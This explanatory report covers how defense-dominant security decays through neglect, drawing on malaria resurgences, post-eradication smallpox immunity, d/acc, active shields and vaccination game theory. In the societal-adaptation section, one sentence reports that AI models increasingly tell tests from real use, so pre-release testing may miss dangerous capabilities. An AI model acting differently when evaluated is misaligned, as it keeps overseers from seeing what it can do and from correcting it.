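# Maintenance and complacency in a defense-dominant world

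## What a defense-dominant state is and what could undo it

In a defense-dominant state, defenders can reliably stop or absorb serious attacks without exhausting their resources. The attacker might be an army, a cybercriminal, an AI system acting on its own or, in a loose sense, a naturally occurring virus. Some writers on advanced technology, especially AI, consider this the best outcome for the world because people could live with dangerous inventions without giving anyone the power to police everybody else. These writers have focused mostly on how to reach such a state. Maintaining it is a separate problem because filters clog, software goes out of date, and the people who run a defense may lose interest once it has worked for a while.

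### The basic terms

The offense-defense balance, a term from military studies, compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. For disease, the comparison is between how easily a pathogen spreads, or how cheaply someone could build one, and the cost of vaccines, testing and clean air. For software, it is between the cost of finding an exploitable flaw and the cost of finding and fixing it first.

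Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, start from an illustration by the scholar Sean Lynn-Jones. If a state needs $3 million of forces to beat a neighbor that has spent $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1. They object that this assumes the same ratio at every scale, and that it treats an attack as a plain win or loss. Their replacement works as follows. Let A be the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and F(A, D) the degree of success the attacker can expect. Pick a level of success S* that matters. The balance is then

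R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

or the defender's spending divided by the least the attacker must spend to reach S*. A higher value means an easier attack. (Lynn-Jones's example comes out as one third, because the fraction is the other way up.) The balance is now a function of D, so it can shift as the defender spends more or less.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on undiscovered software flaws, rising investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, once the defender can close the gaps. An army can march around a wall that covers half a border, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value. Garfinkel and Dafoe point to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border, a gap that Germany's war plan exploited. They were considering rising investment, but the same models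 imply that a defender who lets a finished wall crumble can drop back into the range where attackers gain.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings of the term, including the extent of damage, exposure to coercion and inconvenience. It concludes that asking which side the balance favors is less useful than pushing it further toward defense.

For disease, a defense-dominant state would be one in which each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, so that outbreaks shrink. For software, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes one in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a widely read AI takeover scenario. He argues that if everyone has access to good bug-finding AI, developers will find the flaws in their code before they release it. He admits that this is more optimistic than mainstream opinion among cybersecurity experts.

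Hardening means changing systems, buildings, bodies or institutions so that attacks on them fail or do little harm. Fitting a school with air filters hardens it against airborne disease. In software, one example is seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its security. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, reports that seL4 withstood a full simulated attack that no other software had survived. It adds that the proof depends on assumptions, such as that the model of the underlying hardware is accurate.

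Some hardening is passive defense, which works for long periods without daily action. Examples include sea walls and programs written in a language that rules out a whole class of memory errors. Active defense, such as mosquito spraying, software patching or disease monitoring, works only while people or machines keep acting. Passive defenses also need maintenance, but the amount varies greatly.

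### Why some writers want it as an end point

*Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technology, describes two traps. The first, "small kills all," is that as dangerous tools become cheaper, fewer people can cause more destruction, until someone who wants to cause a catastrophe can afford to. The second is the obvious remedy for the first, a world authority that watches everyone who handles dangerous technology and steps in by force. A post with so much power attracts the people who most want power, and even well-meaning officials become targets for capture or blackmail. The whole system also fails if that single authority does.

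Buterin reasons in much the same way. Where offense is stronger than defense, he expects either catastrophe or a protector who stays in power permanently. In this report's terms, such a protector is a decisive actor, meaning a state, company or AI system strong enough to stop all others from doing something dangerous. If most attacks fail anyway, nobody needs one. Buterin's slogan for this is to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves.

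*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, an international relations paper, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, because attack is difficult and modest arms are enough to deter it. They do worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, because deterrence then takes heavy spending and the wars that still happen are large. A very strong offensive advantage makes war likely but shorter and cheaper. The model covers only two armed states, but if other threats follow the same pattern, a world whose defenses decay would move first toward the intermediate case, which is the worst one.

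### Defensive acceleration and the 2042 pandemic

Buterin calls his program d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and to choose versions that do not give more power to a central authority. His *d/acc* (2025) opens with a story about what success would look like.

It is 2042, and there are reports of a new virus. People are used to such reports, since most come to nothing, and the last two real threats were caught early through wastewater monitoring and open analysis of social media. This time prediction markets put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60 percent. Laboratories sequenced the virus yesterday, and owners of pocket air testers can already download an update that detects it from a single breath or from fifteen minutes of indoor air. Instructions for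 making a vaccine with ordinary hospital equipment should follow within weeks. Most people do nothing yet and rely on the filtered air around them. Two months later the outbreak is over. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeped and stayed home when they tested positive, which, together with the air filtering, reduced transmission enough to stop the virus from spreading. Simulations suggest the disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

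Buterin calls the filtering passive, and by the definition above it is. Most of the rest is active.

| Part of the scenario | Kind of defense | What someone has to keep doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air filtering and ventilation | Passive | Replace filters, service fans, fit out new buildings |
| Wastewater and social media monitoring | Active | Sample and analyze through all the years without an outbreak |
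| Pocket air testers | Active | Carry them, charge them, write an update for each new virus |
| Vaccine instructions within weeks | Active | Keep equipment, supplies and trained staff ready |
| Masks and staying home | Active | Respond to an alarm after many false ones |

Buterin credits the ending to the filtering, the masks and the home isolation more than to the vaccine. The outcome therefore depends on one passive layer, the filtering, and on a public that still reacts by wearing masks and staying home.

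Buterin's reply to AI 2027 gives rough figures for how much each layer might help. Better air might cut transmission fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each case of a disease would infect 12 others in an unprotected city, all three layers together would lower that number to about 0.7, and the outbreak would die out. If people stopped using the testers, each case would infect two others, and the outbreak would double with every round of infection. With filtered air alone, each case would infect three. Buterin's figures are guesses and may be well off, but a defense that relies on several layers can fail when only one lapses.

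In the same essay as the 2042 story, Buterin discusses an emergency power to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, to buy time if AI development turns dangerous. A year of "wartime mode", he writes, "can easily be worth a hundred years of work under conditions of complacency". The hundred is not a measured figure, but if he is even roughly right, this is a problem for the world he hopes to reach, because a place where pandemics fizzle out in two months spends nearly all its time in peacetime mode. The people who update the testers would work at the slower rate for decades, against a danger that few of their neighbors had ever experienced.

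### Active shields

An older proposal tries to take people out of the daily work. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), which popularized nanotechnology, K. Eric Drexler worried that microscopic machines could copy themselves and overrun the living world. He proposed active shields, automated or semi-automated systems that protect without threatening anyone. His example is a space-based defense that fires only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side launched them. Nobody could use it to attack or blockade, and it would be a barrier for both sides, like a sea or a mountain range in earlier wars.

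Drexler wanted such shields to give "permanent protection". He knew that older defenses had never done so, and noted that walls stop invaders only when warriors defend them. The shields are still an active defense, with machines in place of warriors, and somebody has to maintain and update the machines. Drexler calls sloth "perhaps our greatest danger", but he means failing to prepare before the shields exist.

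Peterson and colleagues propose a version in which no single operator controls the shield. A distributed network of systems detects and responds to attacks, and its parts also monitor one another and take physical action against any that malfunction. They call the aim "mutually assured survival". The monitoring would reveal information to people only if it met criteria agreed in advance. Their early example is Thinthread, a US National Security Agency program that encrypted data on individuals until a judge found probable cause. Decisions made just before the attacks of September 11, 2001 ended the program, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it. The example shows that such monitoring is possible, but also that an institution can easily drop the privacy protections that made it acceptable.

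Mutual watching helps with upkeep because working parts can detect a broken neighbor, but only while enough of them work. Foresight Institute makes it a condition of the design that the rest of the system can gather enough force to overcome a part that goes rogue. A flaw shared by every part, or a general decline in servicing, would get past that safeguard. Peterson and colleagues also see a danger before the shield is running, since a country that fears its rivals will finish first has a reason to strike early, and they have no simple answer to it.

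### Societal adaptation

Most work on AI risk tries to control which capabilities developers build and who gets them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, propose adaptation, which means accepting that a capability will spread and changing the rest of society so that it does less damage. Their main reason is that AI is getting cheaper to develop. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As prices fall, controls on developers have to reach ever smaller groups and eventually perhaps individuals. People disagree about how much to rely on these controls and how much on resilience. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that testing before release could also miss dangerous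 capabilities, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

Adaptation can reduce harm at several points. In spear phishing, for example, a criminal writes a convincing email to one chosen person. A company can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, which Bernardi and colleagues class as avoidance. It can train staff and install warning tools, which is defense. If the criminal gets in anyway, the company can make the stolen material less useful by having planted false documents on its servers, which is remedy.

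This proposal includes upkeep more explicitly than the others here. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society assesses risks, looks for responses, carries them out and measures whether they work. They say the cycle must run continually, and they define resilience as the capacity to keep running it. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by one of the paper's authors, gives road safety as a precedent. Deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, because of seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drunk driving. Bernardi and colleagues say good measures go unused because of poor shared understanding, weak institutions and a lack of international coordination. These problems mainly explain why a society might adopt a measure late, but they could also lead it to drop one, a possibility the paper leaves mostly unexplored.

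### Four ways to lose protection

People pay less attention to a threat they no longer see, and this is complacency when they underrate the danger because protection has been working. Governments and companies cut funding after a crisis passes, a pattern known as panic and neglect. New systems are introduced without protection, so the old defenses still work but cover a shrinking share of potential targets. Organizations lose skill as experienced staff leave and nobody practices, until they cannot restore a defense even with the money and the will.

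An attacker can start winning without a better weapon. Suppose the balance is 3:1 in the defender's favor, the defender spends $1 million a year, and the attacker can raise $1 million. The attacker would need $3 million to win, so it fails. After some quiet years, the defender cuts spending to $200,000. The attacker now needs only $600,000 and can win, although the technology favors defense as much as before. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right about gaps, the defender's position could be even worse, because the ratio itself may move toward the attacker as coverage thins.

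*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related point about AI and company networks. The hope that heavy investment will favor defenders assumes that companies actually invest, and an attacker who spends something has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing. As a long-running example, Peterson and colleagues write that most of the techniques for building largely secure computer systems have been known since the 1960s and 1970s, but few were willing to rebuild a multi-trillion-dollar software industry that already stood on insecure foundations.

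Buterin comes close to the problem of complacency when he lists what his defenses depend on. One condition is that a hostile AI must not control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves. People can also lose that motivation without an AI persuading them. Buterin also worries that governments "could get lazy" and all rely on a single security contractor. Even if this never let an attack through, it would again centralize control of the world's protection.

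## How much continuing work a defense needs

How much upkeep (continuing work and money) a defense needs depends a lot on whether it gets rid of a threat or only holds it down. No country routinely vaccinates children against smallpox any more, because the disease is gone from nature. Spraying houses with insecticide can reduce malaria to almost nothing, but the disease usually comes back within a few years if the spraying stops and nothing else has changed. Most of the layers in Buterin's 2042 story resemble the spraying, since air filters and breath testers don't prevent the next virus from appearing. Some defenses fall in between, because they change the conditions that let a threat spread.

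### Control, elimination and eradication

Public health has standard terms for these differences. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, sets out the definitions from a 1997 workshop. Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level, and it lasts only as long as the measures do. Elimination means reducing new infections to zero in one region. Dowdle's examples are measles and polio, and the measures must still continue because travelers can bring the infection back. Eradication means reducing new infections to zero everywhere, permanently, after which the measures can stop. Extinction means the germ no longer exists even in a laboratory, and Dowdle lists no example of it.

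Health agencies often use "elimination" more loosely. For leprosy, "elimination as a public health issue" means fewer than one case in 10,000 people, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond*. *Quantitative analyses and modelling to support achievement of the 2020 goals* says that this is formally control, and calls the situation potentially dangerous. The looser word helps win political support, but a government that believes it has eliminated a disease has an obvious reason to stop funding the work. Experience with leprosy suggests that cutting back at that point at least stalls progress and may let the disease rebound.

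### Why malaria returns to its old level

The basic reproductive number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nothing is being done to control the disease. Malaria spreads through mosquitoes, so its R0 depends on how many mosquitoes there are, how long they live and how often they bite people. *Revisiting the Basic Reproductive Number for Malaria* (Smith, McKenzie and colleagues, 2007) estimated R0 for 121 African populations at values from about one to more than 3,000.

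If some measure fully protects a share p of the population, each case infects R0(1 − p) others on average. The disease dies out when this number stays below one, so p must exceed 1 − 1/R0. That means protecting more than 80% of people if R0 is 5, and more than 99% if R0 is 100.

In the simplest standard model of malaria, the share of people infected settles at

X* = (R0 − 1) / (R0 + γ)

as *Medical and entomological malarial interventions* shows. Here γ is the number of times an average mosquito would pick up the parasite in its life if everyone it bit were infectious. Take γ = 1 for simplicity. With an R0 of 10, about 82% of people are infected at any one time. If a spraying program lowers the reproductive number to 1.2, the infected share falls to 9%. When the program ends, the number goes back to 10 and the share climbs back toward 82%, however many years the spraying lasted. Real infection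 rates differ because this version leaves out immunity.

A lapse in a defense can do more harm if the defense has kept people from building immunity. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* (Greenwood, Zongo and colleagues, 2022) explains that people in malarial areas acquire partial protection through repeated infection. A good program interrupts this, so if it ends abruptly, the people it protected may for a time be at greater risk than if it had never existed. In the reviewed studies of children who took preventive drugs or vaccines, though, the benefits far outweighed the later risk.

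R0 itself can also fall as people drain swamps, pave roads, put screens on their windows and move to cities, where there are fewer mosquitoes per person. These defenses are mostly passive, and they lower the level to which malaria would return. Greenwood and colleagues say a resurgence is not inevitable if a program has greatly reduced the mosquitoes that carry malaria, or if access to diagnosis and treatment has greatly improved, provided these improvements last.

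### A simple model of upkeep

Most defended things are not malarial villages, so a more general model is useful. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose there are N systems, which could be computers, buildings or people, and P of them are protected. Each year defenders repair unprotected systems at a rate r, and protection lapses at a rate d. The stock grows at a rate g, and a share s of the new systems arrive protected. Then

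dP/dt = r(N − P) − d·P + s·g·N

What matters is the protected share, h = P/N. Growth in N dilutes it by g·h each year, which gives

dh/dt = r(1 − h) − d·h + g(s − h)

The share stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, at

h* = (r + gs) / (r + d + g)

The gap between h and h* closes exponentially at the rate r + d + g, so half of it closes in ln 2 / (r + d + g) years.

Suppose protection lapses on about 5% of systems each year (d = 0.05) and the number of systems grows by about 10% a year (g = 0.10). On average, an unprotected system waits about 13 months for a repair if the repair rate is 0.9, and five years if it is 0.2.

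| Situation | r | s | Protected share in the long run | Time to close half the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full repair | 0.9 | 0.5 | 90% | 8 months |
| Repair cut back | 0.2 | 0.5 | 71% | 2 years |
| Repair cut back, new systems mostly protected | 0.2 | 0.95 | 84% | 2 years |
| No repair at all | 0 | 0.5 | 33% | 4.6 years |

Cutting repair from 0.9 to 0.2 therefore lowers protection from about 90% to 71% and triples the unprotected share, from 9.5% to 28.6%. About half of the loss in protection happens in the first two years.

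The cut also looks better at first than it is. Under full repair, defenders fix 8.6% of the stock each year. Right after the cut they fix only 1.9%, a saving of nearly four fifths, while protection has hardly changed. As the backlog grows, the work rises to 5.7% of the stock each year, even at the slower repair rate. In the long run, defenders save only a third of the work and have three times as many unprotected systems. A manager who judged the cut after six months would see nearly all of the saving but little of the harm.

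In the third row, 95% of new systems are secure by default, meaning that they are protected with no extra effort from the user. The protected share then recovers to 84% with no increase in the repair rate. Much new software is not secure by default. More durable protection has a similar effect. If protection lapsed on one system in 200 each year instead of one in 20, the long-run share would be 82%, even with slow repair and s still at 0.5.

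Whether 71% is good enough depends on the threat. Suppose the systems are people and the threat is a disease with an R0 of 5, so outbreaks shrink as long as more than 80% of people are protected. At 90%, each case infects about 0.5 others. After the cut, h declines smoothly, but every outbreak still dies out until h falls below 80%, about two years and three months later, so the consequences arrive fairly suddenly. In the long run, each case infects 1.4 others and outbreaks grow. If s were 0.95, each case would infect 0.8 others in the long run, and outbreaks would shrink.

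Among other simplifications, the model treats all systems as equally important, but an attacker may need only one unprotected system. It also holds the lapse rate, d, constant, although attackers raise it by looking for ways around existing protections.

### What happened when malaria programs weakened

The largest collection of real lapses is in *Malaria resurgence*, by Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012). They searched the literature and found 75 cases, in 61 countries from the 1930s to the 2000s, in which malaria rose for more than a single year or season after control efforts had suppressed it. For 68 of these resurgences (91%), at least one source partly blamed a weakened control program. Sources blamed conditions more favorable to transmission, such as migration or new farmland, for 59%, and resistance to drugs or insecticides for 32%. The categories overlap because most resurgences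 had several suggested causes.

India had an estimated 100 million malaria cases a year early in the twentieth century and about 100,000 in 1965, after a campaign that relied on DDT from the US aid agency. When the American commitment ended, India could not buy or make enough insecticide, and in 1965–66 its supply fell more than 30% short. Cases reached 6 million in 1976. Many mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, but Cohen and colleagues do not consider this a primary cause, since DDT still partly worked and other insecticides were effective. The 1976 peak was far below the level early in the century, so either malaria had not fully returned or India's baseline had fallen in the meantime.

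In Swaziland (now Eswatini), malaria had become so rare by the 1950s that people no longer saw it as a public health problem. The control program shrank from 36 staff to seven by the end of the 1960s, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed. Meanwhile, new sugar plantations were bringing in workers from Mozambique, some of them probably infected, and the farming had made the area better suited to malaria. The record is not enough to separate the effect of these changes from the effect of the smaller program.

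Mauritius eliminated malaria. After receiving its official certificate of elimination, it stopped regular testing and scaled back mosquito control, and a natural disaster then triggered the disease's return. Cohen and colleagues count this among the cases where the work lapsed even though money was apparently available.

Sometimes defenders could not afford the upkeep. In the highlands of western Kenya, three rounds of spraying supported by the World Health Organization (WHO) cut the malaria infection rate to between 0.5% and 2%. In 1957 the local government took over the cost, which was as large as the district's whole health budget. It ended the program, and by 1959 malaria had risen sharply. The spraying worked, but it would not count as defense-dominant because the defenders could not afford to continue it.

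The evidence behind the 91% is thin. The sources suggested 273 causes but analyzed only 45 of them in depth. Of those 45, 27 were weakened programs, which Cohen and colleagues take as support for their conclusion. This is some support, but it is a share of suggested causes and so not directly comparable to the 91%, which is a share of resurgences. The paper's abstract counts funding or resource constraints in 39 of the 68 weakened programs, while its main text counts 37. Either way, funding is the most common problem, ahead of complacency and poor execution at 32.

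A bigger problem is that the review looked only for resurgences. *Modelling the implications of stopping vector control for malaria control and elimination* (Yukich and Chitnis, 2017) points out that the review leaves out places that stopped mosquito control and had no resurgence. The review also has little on places that kept their control programs going. *Relegating malaria resurgences to history* (Newman, 2012), written from the WHO's malaria program, names Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, which reduced malaria from the early 1990s by intensifying and maintaining their efforts. The 91% figure therefore describes only resurgences, and a country that has just reduced malaria can't use it to estimate its own risk of one.

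### How often the gains held

*A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to estimating those odds. It compares 99 national attempts to eliminate malaria with the list of resurgences. Malaria resurged in 36 of the 49 countries that failed to eliminate it, but in only four of the 50 that succeeded. Two of those four later became malaria-free again.

This surprised Smith and colleagues because most of the 50 countries still had mosquitoes capable of carrying malaria, few still ran programs to suppress transmission, and travelers kept bringing the parasite in. The 30 countries with usable records had about 250,000 imported cases and only about 5,000 caught locally. Smith and colleagues estimate that each imported case led to about 0.04 local ones. Since malaria had once sustained itself in all these countries, its ability to spread must have fallen at least fiftyfold.

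One reason is that the successful countries were richer and had less malaria to begin with, though Smith and colleagues find that these differences only partly predict resurgence. Elimination may also help sustain itself. Once people have lost their immunity, nearly everyone who catches malaria gets a fever and sees a doctor, so ordinary clinics find and cure cases before they spread. Upkeep continues, but as part of a health system the country would pay for anyway.

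That may not work everywhere. Yukich and Chitnis note that none of the 30 countries was in sub-Saharan Africa, where transmission is often far more intense. They ran 100,776 simulations of a setting based on western Kenya, in which programs handed out bed nets for some years and then stopped, and the simulation continued for another 20 years. Malaria resurged in 55% of the runs, but that figure overstates the effect of stopping because a quarter of the runs never had nets. In the runs where nets had eliminated or nearly eliminated malaria, it resurged in 36%. It returned more often where more infected people arrived from outside.

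Those percentages depend on which scenarios the researchers chose to run, so 36% is not a forecast. Still, it is much higher than the four in 50 that Smith and colleagues counted. One likely reason is that the simulations keep the underlying conditions fixed, while in many of the real countries housing was improving and people were moving to cities. If so, much of the stability came from those changes, and a government cannot assume that a good spraying program will produce them.

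### A measured lapse on Bioko Island

Records of older resurgences are usually poor, partly because a program that runs out of money also stops counting cases. Bioko, an island of about 270,000 people in Equatorial Guinea, is an exception. It had used indoor spraying since 2004 to bring down very high malaria rates. In 2024, funding negotiations ran late and most prevention stopped, though clinics kept diagnosing and treating patients and pregnant women still received bed nets. Funders agreed in July to pay for prevention again, and spraying ran from late September to December.

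Galick, Hergott and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a one-year interruption to vector control on Bioko Island*, used monthly counts of confirmed cases from public clinics and hospitals, and a yearly household survey that tests everyone who agrees. For each, they estimated the trend before 2024, extended it through 2024, and treated the difference between that projection and the observed figures as the effect of the interruption.

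Health facilities confirmed 15,121 cases in 2024, 41% more than the average for the previous three years. Galick and colleagues estimate that 25.3% of the 2024 cases (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 36.3%) would not have happened if prevention had continued. By that estimate, the interruption raised cases by about a third. In the household survey, the infected share rose from 12.9% to 15.9%.

A new public hospital opened in January 2024 and later took over children's services from the island's main hospital, which could have raised the number of reported cases even if malaria had not changed. Galick and colleagues reply that cases fell rapidly once spraying resumed, including at the new hospital. The survey also suggests that the rise was real, because it tested people at home. But the rise it found was statistically clear only in the district that contains the capital. Two of the other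 three districts had fewer infections than their earlier trends predicted, though that difference could be chance.

Recovery was quick. Insecticide was in short supply and the teams had to leave out some lower-risk areas, but by the end of the year monthly cases were back to about what Galick and colleagues would have expected without the interruption. The upkeep model also recovers quickly, because a gap closes faster at a high repair rate than it opens at a low one. Bioko also had advantages that other places may lack. The lapse was short, treatment never stopped, most people still had their nets, and there was a working program to restart. Galick and colleagues expect that a longer or more complete interruption would have done more harm.

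For malaria, a lapse of some months may be a harmful mistake that a country can correct. The same lapse would be much more dangerous with a threat that can do most of its damage in a single attack, because the defenders might learn about the gap only when someone used it.

### Smallpox after eradication

Smallpox still infected some 10 to 15 million people a year in 1967, according to *The geography of smallpox in England before vaccination*. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Countries could then stop routine vaccination, which is the main advantage of eradication. By contrast, keeping a region free of measles means vaccinating every new generation of children. Keeping out the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living animals, means releasing sterile flies year after year.

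But the vaccine also protected people against related viruses, including the one that causes mpox, formerly called monkeypox. Individual protection lasts well. *Serological differentiation between Mpox infection and vaccine-induced immunity*, a review of the blood tests, cites a study in which more than 90% of vaccinated people still had stable immune responses after 25 to 75 years. Population immunity fell anyway, because everyone born since was born unprotected. In the upkeep model, d is close to zero, but so are r and s. If new people add 2% to the population each year, the protected share halves in about 35 years, or sooner if we include deaths among the vaccinated generation.

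*The global landscape of smallpox vaccination history* (Taube, Rest and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the share of people vaccinated against smallpox now ranges from 7% to 60% across the world's states and provinces. It is highest in parts of countries with older populations, such as Japan and Finland, and among the lowest in Yemen and Ethiopia. It is also low in central and western Africa, where mpox most often passes from animals to people.

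Discover's *Goodbye smallpox vaccination, hello monkeypox* recounts that the officials who certified smallpox eradication knew about mpox but decided that preventing it did not justify continued vaccination. They asked for close monitoring instead. Only 404 cases turned up in Africa between 1981 and 1985, and simulations suggested that outbreaks would die out. The decision looks reasonable on those numbers, but many people still had protection from the old vaccine in those years, so the case count was a poor guide to what would happen without it.

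In one part of the Democratic Republic of Congo, yearly monkeypox infections rose from 72 per million people in the early 1980s to 1,442 per million in 2005–07. Scientific American's *Pox Swap* reports that more than 90% of the later cases were in people born after routine smallpox vaccination ended, though Congo's young population makes that share less striking. *Monkeypox*, a review of modeling studies, provides a better comparison, putting the risk about five times lower for people born before vaccination ended. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of vaccination from that of age, because everyone who got the old vaccine is also older. *Emergence of Monkeypox as the Most Important Orthopoxvirus Infection in Humans* lists falling immunity as one of four possible explanations for the increase, all of which may be at work.

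Evidence from outside Africa also supports a role for immunity. *Effectiveness of historical smallpox vaccination against mpox clade II in men* estimates that the old vaccination was still between 42% and 84% effective in four European countries in 2022. Even 42% is a lot of protection from an injection given half a century earlier.

In 2001, *Outbreak of human monkeypox, Democratic Republic of Congo, 1996 to 1997*, by Hutin, Williams and colleagues, described the mpox virus as spreading too poorly between people to sustain itself. Between 2022 and June 2026, 145 countries and territories reported 185,565 confirmed cases, according to the *Quarterly Regional Situation Report* (2026) of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). In July 2026 the United States and Canada each reported a case of clade I, one branch of the virus, in someone with no recent foreign travel and no known contact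 with a case. By late November, infections in the Americas had been rising for two months, and PAHO was asking governments to strengthen monitoring, laboratories and vaccination, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *PAHO urges heightened surveillance as mpox cases rise in the Americas* (2026). Countries are therefore resuming some of the work that smallpox eradication had let them stop, though for a different and usually milder disease.

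Smallpox itself could return only through human action. Laboratories still hold samples, so in Dowdle's terms the virus is eradicated but not extinct, and somebody has to guard them. Taube and colleagues list a deliberate release among the remaining risks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several groups modeled such a release, and their advice ranged from vaccinating whole nations to isolating cases and tracing contacts. They disagreed largely because there is little good evidence on how smallpox spreads among unvaccinated people, who now make up most of the world's population.

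## Why people relax when protection works

The officials who ended smallpox vaccination knew the virus had stopped circulating. People who cut back other defenses often know much less about the danger, or know about it but expect somebody else to deal with it. These decisions look alike from outside because protection shrinks after a quiet period in each case, but some need no remedy and the others need different ones.

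### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a city has tested its sewage for new viruses for ten years, as in Buterin's 2042 story, without an outbreak. The testing now protects the city less well than at the start. There are at least four possible reasons.

A city may become less vigilant about testing its sewage for new viruses for several reasons. The danger may have fallen. If every building now has filtered air, a new virus might die out whether or not anyone detects it, and the city is right to test less. Or the city may be free riding, which means benefiting from protection that others provide. Its officials know that new viruses still appear, but they expect one of the forty other cities that test their sewage to raise the alarm. The officials may also be mistaking quiet for safety, taking ten years without an outbreak as a sign that dangerous viruses are rare when in fact the testing caught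 three of them early. Or the technicians may still process every sample but overlook a faint positive after thousands of negative results.

Only misreading quiet is complacency in the strict sense, though people use the word for all of these. In that case, the officials underrate the threat because protection has been working. Overlooking rare events is similar, but attention falls without anyone deciding to reduce it. The city with filtered air has judged the danger correctly, and a free rider may have too.

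| Explanation | What would reveal it | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justified cut | Outbreaks stay rare even where nobody nearby tests | Nothing needs fixing |
| Free riding | The city resumes testing when its neighbors stop | Rules, payment or an agreement to share the work |
| Misreading quiet | Officials expect few viruses, but the program's records show several early catches | Evidence of what the testing prevented |
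| Overlooking rare events | Technicians miss positive samples that a supervisor has planted | Practice, second readers, more planted samples |

A city that stops testing may stay safe by free riding on its neighbors' testing, so its safety alone doesn't show that the cut was justified. But if nothing happens, its mayor will say that the testing was unnecessary, and the other cities may stop testing too.

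### The vaccination game

The theory of free riding is best developed for vaccines. A vaccinated child is much less likely to pass on the disease, so vaccination also protects unvaccinated children. As with malaria, outbreaks shrink once the immune share of the population passes 1 − 1/R0, the herd-immunity threshold. Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, found that parents who consider only their own child's risk would not vaccinate enough to reach this threshold. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016), a review of such models, explains why.

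Parents in the game compare the risk they see in the vaccine with the risk they see in the disease if their child catches it. The ratio r is the first risk divided by the second, so r = 0.1 means parents consider the vaccine a tenth as dangerous as the disease.

An unvaccinated child may never catch the disease, though. If a share x of children get the vaccine, an unvaccinated child's lifetime chance of infection is

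π(x) = 1 − 1 / ((1 − x)R0)

as long as the disease is still circulating. This chance falls as coverage rises, and it reaches zero at the herd-immunity threshold. The model assumes that parents know it.

A self-interested parent vaccinates if r is less than π(x). At low coverage the disease is the bigger danger, so more parents vaccinate and coverage rises. It stops rising when π(x) has fallen to r, because then nobody gains by switching. Game theorists call such a point a Nash equilibrium. Setting π(x) equal to r and solving for x gives

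x* = 1 − 1 / ((1 − r)R0)

In a model where parents weigh only the risks to their own child, any perceived risk from the vaccine keeps coverage below the herd immunity threshold of 1 − 1/R0, where R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. At the threshold, an unvaccinated child runs no risk of infection in this model, so even a slight worry about the vaccine is enough to put a parent off. If r is the perceived risk of the vaccine divided by that of the disease, coverage falls short of the threshold by r / ((1 − r)R0). Once r exceeds 1 − 1/R0, nobody vaccinates.

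For measles, the review uses R0 values between 13 and 17. With an R0 of 15, the threshold is 93.3%. Self-interest would lead to the following coverage.

| Perceived risk of vaccine relative to measles (r) | Coverage | Shortfall in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 93.27% | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 92.6% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 6.7 |
| 0.67 | 80% | 13.3 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 93.3 |

At r = 0.1, measles never disappears, and one in ten unvaccinated people eventually catches it.

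The shortfall is very small unless parents think the vaccine is quite dangerous. Measles kills roughly one to three of every 1,000 children who catch it in the United States, while life-threatening allergic reactions follow only a few vaccine doses in a million. Well-informed free riders would therefore bring coverage to just under the threshold. This would prevent measles from being eliminated, but it wouldn't leave a fifth of a town's children unvaccinated. That would happen only if parents thought the vaccine was two thirds as dangerous as measles, or if something outside the game kept them from vaccinating.

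The ratio r can also rise for several reasons. Distrust raises it when parents overestimate the danger of the vaccine, and complacency raises it when they underestimate the danger of measles because they have never seen a case. Poor access raises it too, because losing a day's wages to visit the clinic adds to the cost of the vaccine. Coverage figures alone can't separate these causes.

Bauch and Earn also found that coverage is hard to restore after a vaccine scare, even if parents stop worrying. As coverage rises, an unvaccinated child becomes safer, so each additional parent has less reason to vaccinate. England had such a scare after a 1998 paper, since retracted, linked the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. Coverage among two-year-olds fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04 and did not recover until about 2012. Lingering distrust probably also slowed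 the recovery.

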